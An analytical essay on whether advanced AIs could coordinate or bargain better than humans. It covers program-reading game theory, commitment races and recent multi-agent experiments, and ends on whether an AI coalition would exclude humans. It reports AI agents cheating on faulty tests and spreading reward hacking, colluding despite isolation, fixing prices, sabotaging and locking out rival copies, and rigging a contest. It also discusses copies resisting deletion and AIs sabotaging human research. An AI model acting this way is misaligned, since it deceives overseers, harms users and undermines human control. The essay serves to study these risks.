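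For example, an owner could train one excellent engineer, run a thousand copies for a week and keep only the copy that learned most. Each copy would face a 99.9% chance of deletion, so one that cared about its own survival would have reason to resist. Owners would therefore prefer to copy engineers that cared only about the project. Shulman thought superorganisms might override human values but might also make global coordination problems easier to solve. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treats the paper as support for a forecast he had long disputed, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

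But copies don't always share an aim. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that an AI's aims may refer to itself. If an AI wants to be the one that bends as much metal as possible, a perfect copy will want the same for itself, and the two will compete for metal. Salib thinks such aims are likely, because an AI learns little unless training rewards it for what it does itself. Copies also have different experiences once they start work, so each of a billion copies of the same person might become loyal to the people it worked with.

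Dai's argument about economies of scale avoids this problem by assuming that all the copies try to do what one person wants. In many industries, large firms have an advantage because they can spread their fixed costs over more output. But coordination costs grow faster than the number of people, which eventually stops companies from growing. Suppose that each worker produces 10 units, the firm has a fixed cost of 1,000, and coordinating *n* workers costs 0.01*n*². Profit per worker is highest, at about 3.7, when the firm has 316 workers. If AI workers cut the coordination cost to a hundredth of that, the best size rises to 3,162 workers and profit per worker to about 9.4. If the coordination cost disappears, profit per worker keeps rising as the firm grows.

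Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. Some governments might therefore put all their country's productive resources under one AGI, loyal to a leader or a small group, and outcompete countries unwilling to do the same.

This probably overstates the savings. The costs Dai lists, such as monitoring staff and haggling with suppliers, come from differences in values. But Hanson has remarked that even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly, as the two agencies did when they put different prices on a life. Copies would still have to tell each other what they had learned and work out who should do what. Software can do that faster than people can, but a larger organisation still has more to pass on. Even so, copying seems more likely than merging to matter soon, because it requires no new way of reading or combining minds.

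### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before moving. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Suppose the two prisoners each submit a program that cooperates (stays silent) if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise defects. Each prisoner gets 3. A prisoner who submits a different program gets at most 2, because the other prisoner's program will defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the prisoners play only once and no gang will punish a confession.

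*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. Its weakness is that it recognises only exact copies of itself. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that a programmer could break the cooperation by adding a comment to one copy, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

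A better program would respond to what its opponent does instead of how its opponent's code is written. It could simulate the other program and copy its move, but if the other program does the same, the simulations never end. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a solution in which each program sometimes cooperates without simulating, say one time in a hundred, and otherwise copies the move it sees. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after a hundred steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, so all the others do too. A program that always defects can exploit one of these programs only one time in a hundred.

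Barasz and colleagues' own program, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe what programs do. As long as those axioms prove only true statements about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

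When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so one might expect them to be stuck. In fact they cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first found the proof, which goes as follows:

1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate. The same is true with the two swapped.
2. Any proof that both cooperate yields a proof about each of them. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate.
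3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so Peano arithmetic can prove it.
4. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if Peano arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P.
5. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". By steps 3 and 4, Peano arithmetic can prove P. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs, and cooperates.

Step 4 is surprising. Löb's theorem implies that Peano arithmetic can prove "if Peano arithmetic proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can prove anyway. Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic believes this for every S, and might expect Peano arithmetic to be able to prove it for every S too.

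Two FairBots will cooperate even if programmers wrote them in different languages. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 when defecting would have earned it 4. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

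Small changes to the rule can reverse the result. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) considers a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces this program. The logic works the same way for both words, so because two FairBots cooperate, two trusting programs must both defect. When a FairBot meets a trusting program, the same swap shows that they must make opposite moves. Since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects while the trusting program cooperates and gets the worst payoff.

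### Limited time and unreadable code

Real programs can't search for proofs forever. Critch showed that FairBots that give up after checking all proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if that length is great enough. Levine reports that in July 2026 an AI model found a gap in the published proof, which Critch then corrected. Duclaux and colleagues have checked a version of the result by computer. They proved theorems about what their programs would do, without running the searches. Nobody knows how long the proofs have to be, and searching through all of them is impractical.

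A limit on proof length can also keep an agent from recognizing that another will cooperate, because proving that a search will fail can take longer than carrying out the search. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except one particular opponent, which isn't FairBot. The program would therefore cooperate with FairBot, but whether FairBot can prove this within its limit depends on an unsolved problem in logic. If it can't, it will defect. An agent might do better if it didn't require proof. Levine mentions logical induction, a method that assigns something like probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

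An agent may also be unable to read all of another agent's code. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other player sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players confess. Testing the other program first won't solve this if that program can detect that it is being tested.

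Partial information can be enough for cooperation, however. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations made up of eight kinds of program, and varied how much each program could learn about its opponent's identity and how confident it had to be before cooperating. In one set of simulations, programs that required 80% confidence went from all defecting to all cooperating when they received 48% of the information needed to identify an opponent instead of 47%. Programs that required 50% confidence needed only 14% of the information, and those that required certainty needed all of it. These programs were only a few lines long and came from a short list that every player knew, whereas an AI that met a stranger would have far more possibilities to rule out.

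Mutual inspection might also help with private information about strength, such as Japan's in 1904. Assadi suggests that states might be able to share it safely through zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing why it is true. The United States might be able to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing where its submarines are. But such a proof shows only that someone calculated correctly from certain data, and the other side would still need a reason to believe that the data described real submarines.

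### Jointly built enforcers

Reading a program is of little use if its owner can show you one program and run another. Assadi describes an idea from Bostrom and Shulman that could avoid this problem. The parties to an agreement would build "treaty bots", robots that enforce the agreement whatever their makers later want. In the canal dispute, a treaty bot could collect the revenue and pay the declining state its $70 every year, however strong the other state became.

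For smaller agreements, decentralised cryptographic escrow services could hold the parties' deposits. Such services already exist, though people mostly use them for ransomware and other crimes.

Rivals who build an enforcer together have to be sure that neither has hidden a flaw in it. Assadi illustrates the danger with the Underhanded C Contest, an annual competition to write a program that looks harmless to experts but contains malicious code. In 2015 the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative on a disarmament scenario in which two states had agreed to let inspectors measure objects presented as nuclear warheads. To protect military secrets, a computer would compare each measurement with that of a trusted object and report only whether they matched. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as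 a warhead. A state could have used the program to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

The trick might not have worked in a programming language designed for formal verification, where a computer can check a proof that a program meets its specification. Superintelligent agents would presumably be very good at producing such proofs. But a program can meet a specification that leaves something out, and the party that understands the machine better is more likely to notice the omission and keep quiet about it. The stakes would also be much higher than in an ordinary inspection, because an enforcer that can overpower both its makers could give everything to whichever one had corrupted it.

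### The race to commit first

An AI might be able to bind itself by rewriting its own code so that it has to keep a promise. Unfortunately, it could bind itself to a threat in the same way. Take the $100 dispute again, in which war is worth $30 to each side. If A binds itself to fight unless it gets $69, B does best to accept $31. But B can do the same to A. Suppose that they split the money equally if neither commits:

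| | B commits to demanding $69 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A commits to demanding $69 | 30, 30 | 69, 31 |
| A waits | 31, 69 | 50, 50 |

Each agent wants to commit if the other waits, and to wait if the other commits. If neither can see what the other is doing, then in the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each commits 95% of the time and the chance of war is about 90%. Smaller demands are much safer. If each could commit only to demanding $60, each would do so half the time, and the chance of war would be 25%.

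In what Kokotajlo calls a commitment race, each agent tries to commit before its rival does. An agent that takes time to study its rival may find that the rival has already committed, and then it has to give way. This gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought carefully, and the pressure is greatest on those that can rewrite themselves in an instant. Humans are partly protected because they are bad at binding themselves, so a leader who makes a reckless threat can usually back down.

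If the agents can read each other's code, they can make conditional commitments. Each could submit a program that accepts an equal split of $100 if the other program does too, and fights if the other demands more. But they may disagree about what is fair. If one side's program accepts no less than $60 because that side contributed more, and the other's accepts no less than $50, they will fight.

Levine describes a more modest remedy, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call a safe Pareto improvement. People who send agents to bargain for them change the agents' options and incentives so that no sender is left worse off, without having to predict how the bargaining will go. For instance, both sides could tell their agents to bargain as they otherwise would, but to replace any war with a coin toss for the $100. The toss is worth $50 to each side, while a war is worth $30. But like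 the die roll in place of a war, it would work only if the two sides could already enforce the result.

### How far the general argument goes

Dai also has an argument that doesn't rely on any of these mechanisms. Evolution has tried only a small range of possible minds, and AI designers (or competition among AIs) will eventually try many more. Some of those minds will be much better at coordinating than humans. Since coordination is a great advantage, designers and competition will favour them, unless coordinating well requires giving up something even more useful.

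One objection is that evolution often favors freeloaders, who benefit from cooperation without contributing to it. Dai replies that cooperation is an advantage when some mechanism ensures it is mutual, which the methods above are supposed to do. AIs may also have a simpler advantage. Most voters don't understand much economics, and public policy is worse as a result, but a population of AIs could all be as capable as the best of them.

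Hanson has said he finds it implausible that AI will be vastly better at coordination and would need to hear good arguments for it. Dai's argument is a good reason to think that excellent coordinators are possible and may eventually win, but a much weaker reason to expect the first superintelligent AIs to coordinate that well, because their developers will have chosen the designs mainly for other abilities.

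Assadi's main doubt is about neural networks. If future AIs resemble today's machine learning systems on a much larger scale, they may be no better at understanding or rewriting their own code than people are at understanding or rewriting their brains. Exchanging code would then be like exchanging brain scans. Assadi allows that such systems might later redesign themselves to be easier to read, to help them coordinate, but they might have to make their most important agreements before then.

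Software could also cheat more easily than people, whose bodies make it hard to hide from the police or impersonate someone else. A program that can copy itself to computers anywhere in the world could break an agreement and disappear. AIs may also differ from each other more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. A very large AI can't hide as easily because it needs a lot of computing power, but this protects its partners only while computers that powerful are scarce and someone tracks them.

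More intelligence helps both liars and those trying to catch them, and nobody knows which it will help more. Assadi thinks it is too early to be very confident that technology will favour transparency over deception. That seems right, but the same uncertainty is an equally good reason not to be confident that AIs will coordinate no better than humans.

### Distrusting one's successor

Agents who want to merge by building a successor also face the difficulty that the successor might threaten them. Salib argues, about self-improvement, that an improved AI would threaten the original for the same reasons that a powerful AI threatens humans. Salib is responding to most forecasts of AI risk, which assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

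Salib imagines an AI that is rewarded in training for making paperclips and learns to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and learns to value casting. This is a disaster for the first AI, because the successor will use all the metal for something the first AI doesn't care about.

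Experiments have produced milder versions of this problem. In one that Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training, there were always more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

Two AIs that built a joint successor would run the same risk. They might agree on a fair weighted sum of telescopes and gardens, then train a successor that pursued something else. They would need to solve the alignment problem before either could safely hand over its resources.

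Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger that a successor might have different aims before they can prevent it, because recognising the danger is easier than building a successor, and building one is easier than aligning it. On this view, AIs of roughly human ability would want to pause self-improvement. But they would also face a race, since each might fear that another would improve itself first. Salib thinks they could handle this better than human developers have, by showing each other their code, by recognising copies of themselves, or because there would be few of them at first. They might also sabotage human research by corrupting data and adding bugs.

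The first of these reasons fits badly with the rest of the argument. Salib acknowledges in a footnote that reading another AI's code may be hard. If AIs can't understand neural networks well enough to align a successor, they probably can't check that a rival has no plans to build one. If they can understand them that well, they have much less to fear from a successor. Small numbers are a better reason, since the first AI that could improve itself would have no rival of its own kind. But its developers might already have decided to train its replacement.

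## How well present AI systems act together

Nobody can yet observe superintelligent agents making agreements, but researchers have run many experiments on today's language models. Some test whether one model acts consistently, and others test whether several models act like a single agent. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other, just as the hospital council's votes formed a cycle even though each member had consistent preferences.

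### How consistent one model is

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times to see whether they failed the same way each time. They divided a model's error into bias, which is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from each other.

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance ÷ error

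Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and three models each answer it four times:

| | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| Model B | 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model C | 10, 10, 10, 14 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 75% |

Model A is wrong in the same way every time, as an agent with the wrong goal might be. Model B's errors are inconsistent. Model C is the most accurate of the three, but most of its error comes from variance.

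Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. These models reason in writing before they answer, and the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance (their error incoherence). This was not only because harder tasks take longer. Among attempts at the same question, the longer half had higher error incoherence than the shorter half, though the two halves were about equally accurate.

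Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent, and perhaps slightly less consistent. The team also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

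Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If Model C averaged three independent answers, its variance would fall from 3 to 1 and its error incoherence from 75% to 50%. A group of copies that pooled their answers could therefore be more consistent than any single copy, but it would still have any bias the copies shared. Pooling is harder for actions than for answers, because an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

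The study grew out of a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a member of the team, published in 2023. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals and plants, well-known humans, and organisations such as companies and governments. Five other people ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by how well a single consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. Entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent, and this was true of organisations too. One reader found this believable, since Google can do far more now than when it had ten employees but is probably less coherent. Another pointed out that people list organisations they have heard of, and an organisation that is neither clever nor well run seldom becomes famous. Leaving out such organisations could make intelligence and coherence look opposed even if they aren't.

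Critics of the newer study objected that error incoherence has little to do with pursuing a goal persistently. A model with a squared bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 would have an error incoherence of 99.9%, yet it would hardly ever go wrong. The measure can also rise because a model has improved. On a task with a single pass-or-fail test, a model that passes a fraction *p* of the time has an error of 1 − *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so its error incoherence is *p*. If its pass rate rose from 10% to 90%, its error incoherence would also rise from 10% to 90%. The critics added that developers are working hard to make models complete long tasks, which requires the persistence that the measure leaves out.

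One of the researchers replied that developers train models to make fewer errors, not to change the kind of errors they make. On this view, it would still be good news if a model's departures from its intended goal varied between copies and over time, because the copies would then be less likely to pursue the same wrong goal. The team conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name and revised its summary to stress that the measure describes the makeup of errors, not their number. In that summary, Hägele and colleagues say their results offer some support for the idea that future AI failures will resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

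These results are weak evidence about superintelligence. The models date from the summer of 2025, and newer ones can work alone for much longer. Most of the tasks also had a known right answer, so they make errors easy to measure but can't reveal a hidden goal. The results are better evidence against assuming that larger models automatically become more reliable on long tasks.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) studied preferences instead of errors and found a more orderly pattern. They asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and checked how well one utility function could account for all the choices. The fit was better for larger models, which suggests that they would be harder to money-pump. This is compatible with the other study, because an agent can have consistent preferences and still make a different mistake each time it acts on them.

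### Agents that share coding work

Software is a convenient test of teamwork because a computer can check the result. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of AI agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. An agent here is a language model that can edit files and run programs. The agents could send each other messages at any time. Pairs that used OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that added both features. Messages reduced direct clashes between the agents' edits but did not raise the success rate. Many messages were vague or came too late, and agents broke promises and misjudged what their partners were doing.

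In those tasks the agents knew they had a partner. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied agents that work for different people and may not know about each other. For example, one person wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants to be able to sort it in reverse. Both can have what they want, but both agents need to change the same line of code. In other tasks, the agents write separate pieces that have to fit together. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both people:

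| | Both change the same code | Separate pieces must fit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with messages at checkpoints | 22% | 71% |
| Two at once, with messages, and each knows the other's request | 56% | 83% |

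Six other combinations of models and software showed the same broad pattern. The agents mostly had the skill to do the work. In 58% of the failures where two agents changed the same code, each agent's half passed its own tests, but the halves didn't work together. Letting agents check their work against the tests in advance raised a single agent's success rate on these tasks to 98%, but two separate agents reached only 38%.

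Conflicting interests can't explain the failures either, since a solution that satisfied both people always existed. Private information in Fearon's sense can't explain them, because neither agent had a reason to hide its request. Telling each agent what the other had to do recovered most of the loss, but agents that could have asked each other did much worse. They read messages late or never, or agreed on a sound design and then broke it through a detail as small as a variable name.

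Taking turns worked well for two agents, but with a hundred agents, each would have to wait for 99 others. Agents taking turns also overwrote another agent's work more often when they could see the history of earlier edits (30% of handovers) than when they saw only the current code (15%). They often seemed to treat the earlier edits as failed attempts at their own task.

These tests don't measure how often agents clash in ordinary work, because researchers chose tasks that made clashes likely. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) found that changes made in parallel broke each other in 97% of runs on tasks of that kind. When they used pairs of real changes to Django, a popular tool for building websites, the changes broke each other in one of 834 runs. But people had already reviewed these changes and probably removed most conflicts, so the rate in ordinary work could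 lie anywhere between those two figures.

Agents can fail to cooperate even when helping each other has no downside. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, told eight models to maximise their group's revenue in a setting where an agent lost nothing by helping another. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, and the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information from the others even though they gained nothing by it, so a prisoner's dilemma can't explain their behaviour.

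Newer models do better in some respects. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 copies of a model worked on a text-based fantasy game for 12 hours. Groups of 80 that used Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 each proposed nearly a thousand changes but merged few of them into the game. Groups that used Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only groups that used Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, shared files and still got their changes accepted, though the games were bad whichever model was used.

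Anthropic also tested whether groups could pool what their members knew. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. The weaker groups tended to base their decision on what everyone already knew, as human committees often do.

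Agents need less coordination when they can make progress separately, as the Afghan resistance groups could. In another of Anthropic's tests, 45 copies of Mythos Preview shared a forum while searching 15 programs for security flaws. They built their own tools, specialised in different kinds of flaw, and found 266 flaws. Copies that worked alone found 21, but they processed about a quarter as much text and were told to search only certain parts of each program. In the parts that both groups searched, they found flaws at a similar rate for the effort involved. The first group's advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from being free to search elsewhere and from processing more text, although the forum may have helped the agents decide where to look.

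### Games with a shared cost

The fishers of Alanya kept their fishery going by agreeing on rules and watching each other. Language models have done poorly at similar tasks. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites the GovSim experiment, in which most groups of models failed to preserve a shared renewable resource. Other games suggest that when models do cooperate, they may do so out of habit rather than in response to the situation.

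Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had five models play a game about preventing a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they lose everything with probability *p*. Each player keeps 20 units if everyone contributes an equal share of 20, and an average of 40 × (1 − *p*) if nobody contributes, so the group gains by preventing the disaster only if *p* is above one half. In an earlier experiment with human players, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

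Four of the five models paid about 20 units at every risk above zero, and four paid even at zero risk, when the payment was wasted. When Huynh and colleagues asked which strategy earned more at a given risk, several models answered correctly and then paid the same amount as before. This is a reason to be cautious about *Utility Engineering*, because the choices a model states when asked may not predict what it does. Most models paid less at zero risk after being told that only their own final payoff mattered, but only one then paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

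A fixed habit that works well among copies of one model can fail badly when a different model joins. Six copies of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 2 units in almost every round and always reached the target. When Alibaba's Qwen3-235B took one of the six seats, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool at 118, 2 units short of the target. At a 90% risk of disaster, that shortfall cut the expected payoff of each player who had contributed in full from 20 to 2. The game resembles a stag hunt that fails if one hunter is absent. Groups of models that habitually contributed more than necessary could absorb the same shortfall.

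Competition between models rewarded the one that paid least in some populations but not in others. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which players tend to switch to whichever model is earning more. In a population of six, all in one group, Qwen3-235B won, because whoever pays less than the rest of a group ends up with more than they do. At a 90% risk, models selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. But in a population of 30 that mixed at random into groups of six, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite won when the risk was 50% or 90%. A model that makes its group miss the target can earn more than the other members of that group and still earn less than players in other groups.

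Small changes in presentation can affect a model's choices more than the payoffs do. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared twelve models with human players in several games. In one, four players can each pay into a pool that benefits them all. People typically pay in about half of what they have at first, then less as the game goes on. Eight of the eleven models that Bin Tareaf could compare started at about the human level, but none finished at that level. In another test, swapping the order of two options reduced one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. A human player might also be sensitive to wording, but a change that large makes it hard to say the model had any settled willingness to cooperate.

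### How cheating spreads

Agents can also influence each other without trying to coordinate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The agents had instructions not to cheat on the tests and to report a problem they couldn't solve. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

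When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that could see each other's earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat in one experiment, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated.

Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat. There is good evidence for this, because agents copied the same code more often when it was labeled "accepted" than when it was labeled "rejected". But agents could also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that honest code can't pass, which would explain why so many copied it even when it was labeled "rejected". Being in a team did not by itself cause much cheating. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated when they had no earlier work to look at and had not been told how the system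 accepted work. Among agents who worked alone but knew that any code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12% when they warned the others. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with small teams, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

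The habit of cheating didn't always last. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the networks. Some models also didn't copy the cheating they saw. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so whether a model copies cheats may depend on its version and the task as much as on the company that made it.

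Each of these agents was trying to get its own code to pass and learned how from its neighbours, without needing a common plan. Testing the agents one at a time would still have badly underestimated how much they would cheat as a group. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the same point about real deployments, where a group of agents may be unsafe even if each member is safe.

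In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents deliberately worked together, although they were meant to be isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry into the incident by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. Poor results on shared coding tasks are therefore not a reliable upper limit on what present agents can do together.

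### What copies of one model can show

Many of these experiments used copies of a single model, and copies can appear to coordinate when they merely share the same tendencies. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new version of a program the same name. Bin Tareaf had 24 copies meet in pairs and try to settle on one name from a list of ten. They usually succeeded, partly because they started out favoring the same names. When each agent saw the list in its own random order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long for seven of the eight models tested, and the eighth no longer reached it reliably.

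Thinking alike can also be a disadvantage. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They all responded to delays by sending requests more often, and in one run the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the copies all chose the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment. Identical programs can cooperate by recognising each other, as CliqueBot does, but being identical did not help the copies in this test cooperate that way.

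Researchers can learn something about agents with different aims by giving copies of the same model different instructions. Anthropic had three to eight copies act as rival sellers of the same product, each told to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they used a public price list to match each other's prices. The sellers had conflicting interests over who made each sale, but higher prices benefited them all at the buyers' expense.

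In a harsher test by Anthropic, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies quickly mistook each other's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Sharing a model did not give the copies a common aim, which supports Salib's doubts about copies, although here their instructions gave them different aims. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though in some, one agent first won by force and then let the others back in.

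This doesn't show that more capable agents with different values will make peace. The three copies disagreed about a programming language, but they had the same training and presumably shared most of what it had taught them, including a readiness to ask a human to settle the matter, as they did in many of the truces. Two AIs from rival developers might have much less in common. The games with mixed groups are closer to that case, and in them one unfamiliar partner was often enough to ruin the result. But habit, rather than a different goal, kept that partner from paying, so those games don't show how agents with deeply different aims would bargain either.

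The experiments also left out the methods that might give superintelligent agents an advantage. None of the agents could read another's code, merge its values with another's or build an enforcer. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents improvised a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest. The agent using Rust looked for rules that would seem neutral but favour its own version, and it won. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, although nothing forced them to. They may have had little reason to fight on, unlike Country A, which would have attacked after losing the die roll because it cared so much about winning.

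## Whether a coalition of AIs would include humans

If AIs learn to make reliable agreements with each other, they could use them to protect humans or to divide up what humans own. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different aims sharing a world with humanity. He thinks the natural outcome is that the 20 cooperate with each other but not with humans, partly because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

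In one of Yudkowsky's examples, people use one AI to check another. The first AI designs microscopic machines and has a hidden goal of making staples. The second inspects the designs and has a hidden goal of making paperclips. The designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any inspector that lets a dangerous design through. This works only if the inspector can verify the commitment, and Yudkowsky thinks no human-level mind could do that.

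Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligences can verify each other's commitments.
2. Humans can't verify a superintelligence's commitments.
3. An agreement protects only those who can verify its terms.
4. The superintelligences gain more by leaving humans out than by including them.

Therefore they will cooperate with each other and not with humanity.

### Does protection require verification?

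Superintelligences might not be able to read each other's code, since neural networks are hard to interpret even for the people who train them. If they couldn't, they would have to rely on reputations, deposits and courts, as people do, and humans could take part on similar terms.

Humans also might not need to understand a superintelligence to check its promises. A short program that people understand can check a very long proof, and people could employ an AI they trusted as an inspector. But the proof might leave out something important, and another AI might bribe the inspector, as in Yudkowsky's example. Humans would also have trouble making binding promises of their own.

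The weakest premise is that an agreement protects only those who can verify it. Treaties protect whales, which can't verify them, because some of the countries that negotiated them wanted whales to survive. A coalition of AIs might protect humans in the same way if one member cared about humans and the others needed its consent. Yudkowsky himself has said that very little concern would be enough. In an online exchange with Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, he said that a superintelligence could copy human minds onto a small computer and give them a million years of happy life using a trivial amount of resources, but that nobody knows how to build an AI that wants to do this. The argument therefore depends more on what the AIs want than on which parties can read each other's code.

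D'Angelo asked why a balance of power among AIs couldn't uphold the law. When Yudkowsky answered that the AIs would form a coalition without humans, D'Angelo compared them to lawyers. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other more often than with the people they represent, yet the system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers can't casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo said they wouldn't want to even if they could. Yudkowsky agreed that many wouldn't, but said that building an AI like that is the unsolved problem.

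The comparison does show that a shared language isn't enough to make professionals conspire against their clients. But a defence lawyer who betrayed clients could lose income, a licence and possibly their freedom, because people outside the profession pay the fees and control the police. AIs would be in a similar position only as long as humans could reward and punish them.

### Law among the strong

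Robin Hanson is more hopeful about law. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares preparing for a future with robots vastly more capable than people to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they most need the locals to respect their property. If the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans, humans could live comfortably on their savings. Hanson therefore wants today's legal institutions to survive into the age of AI.

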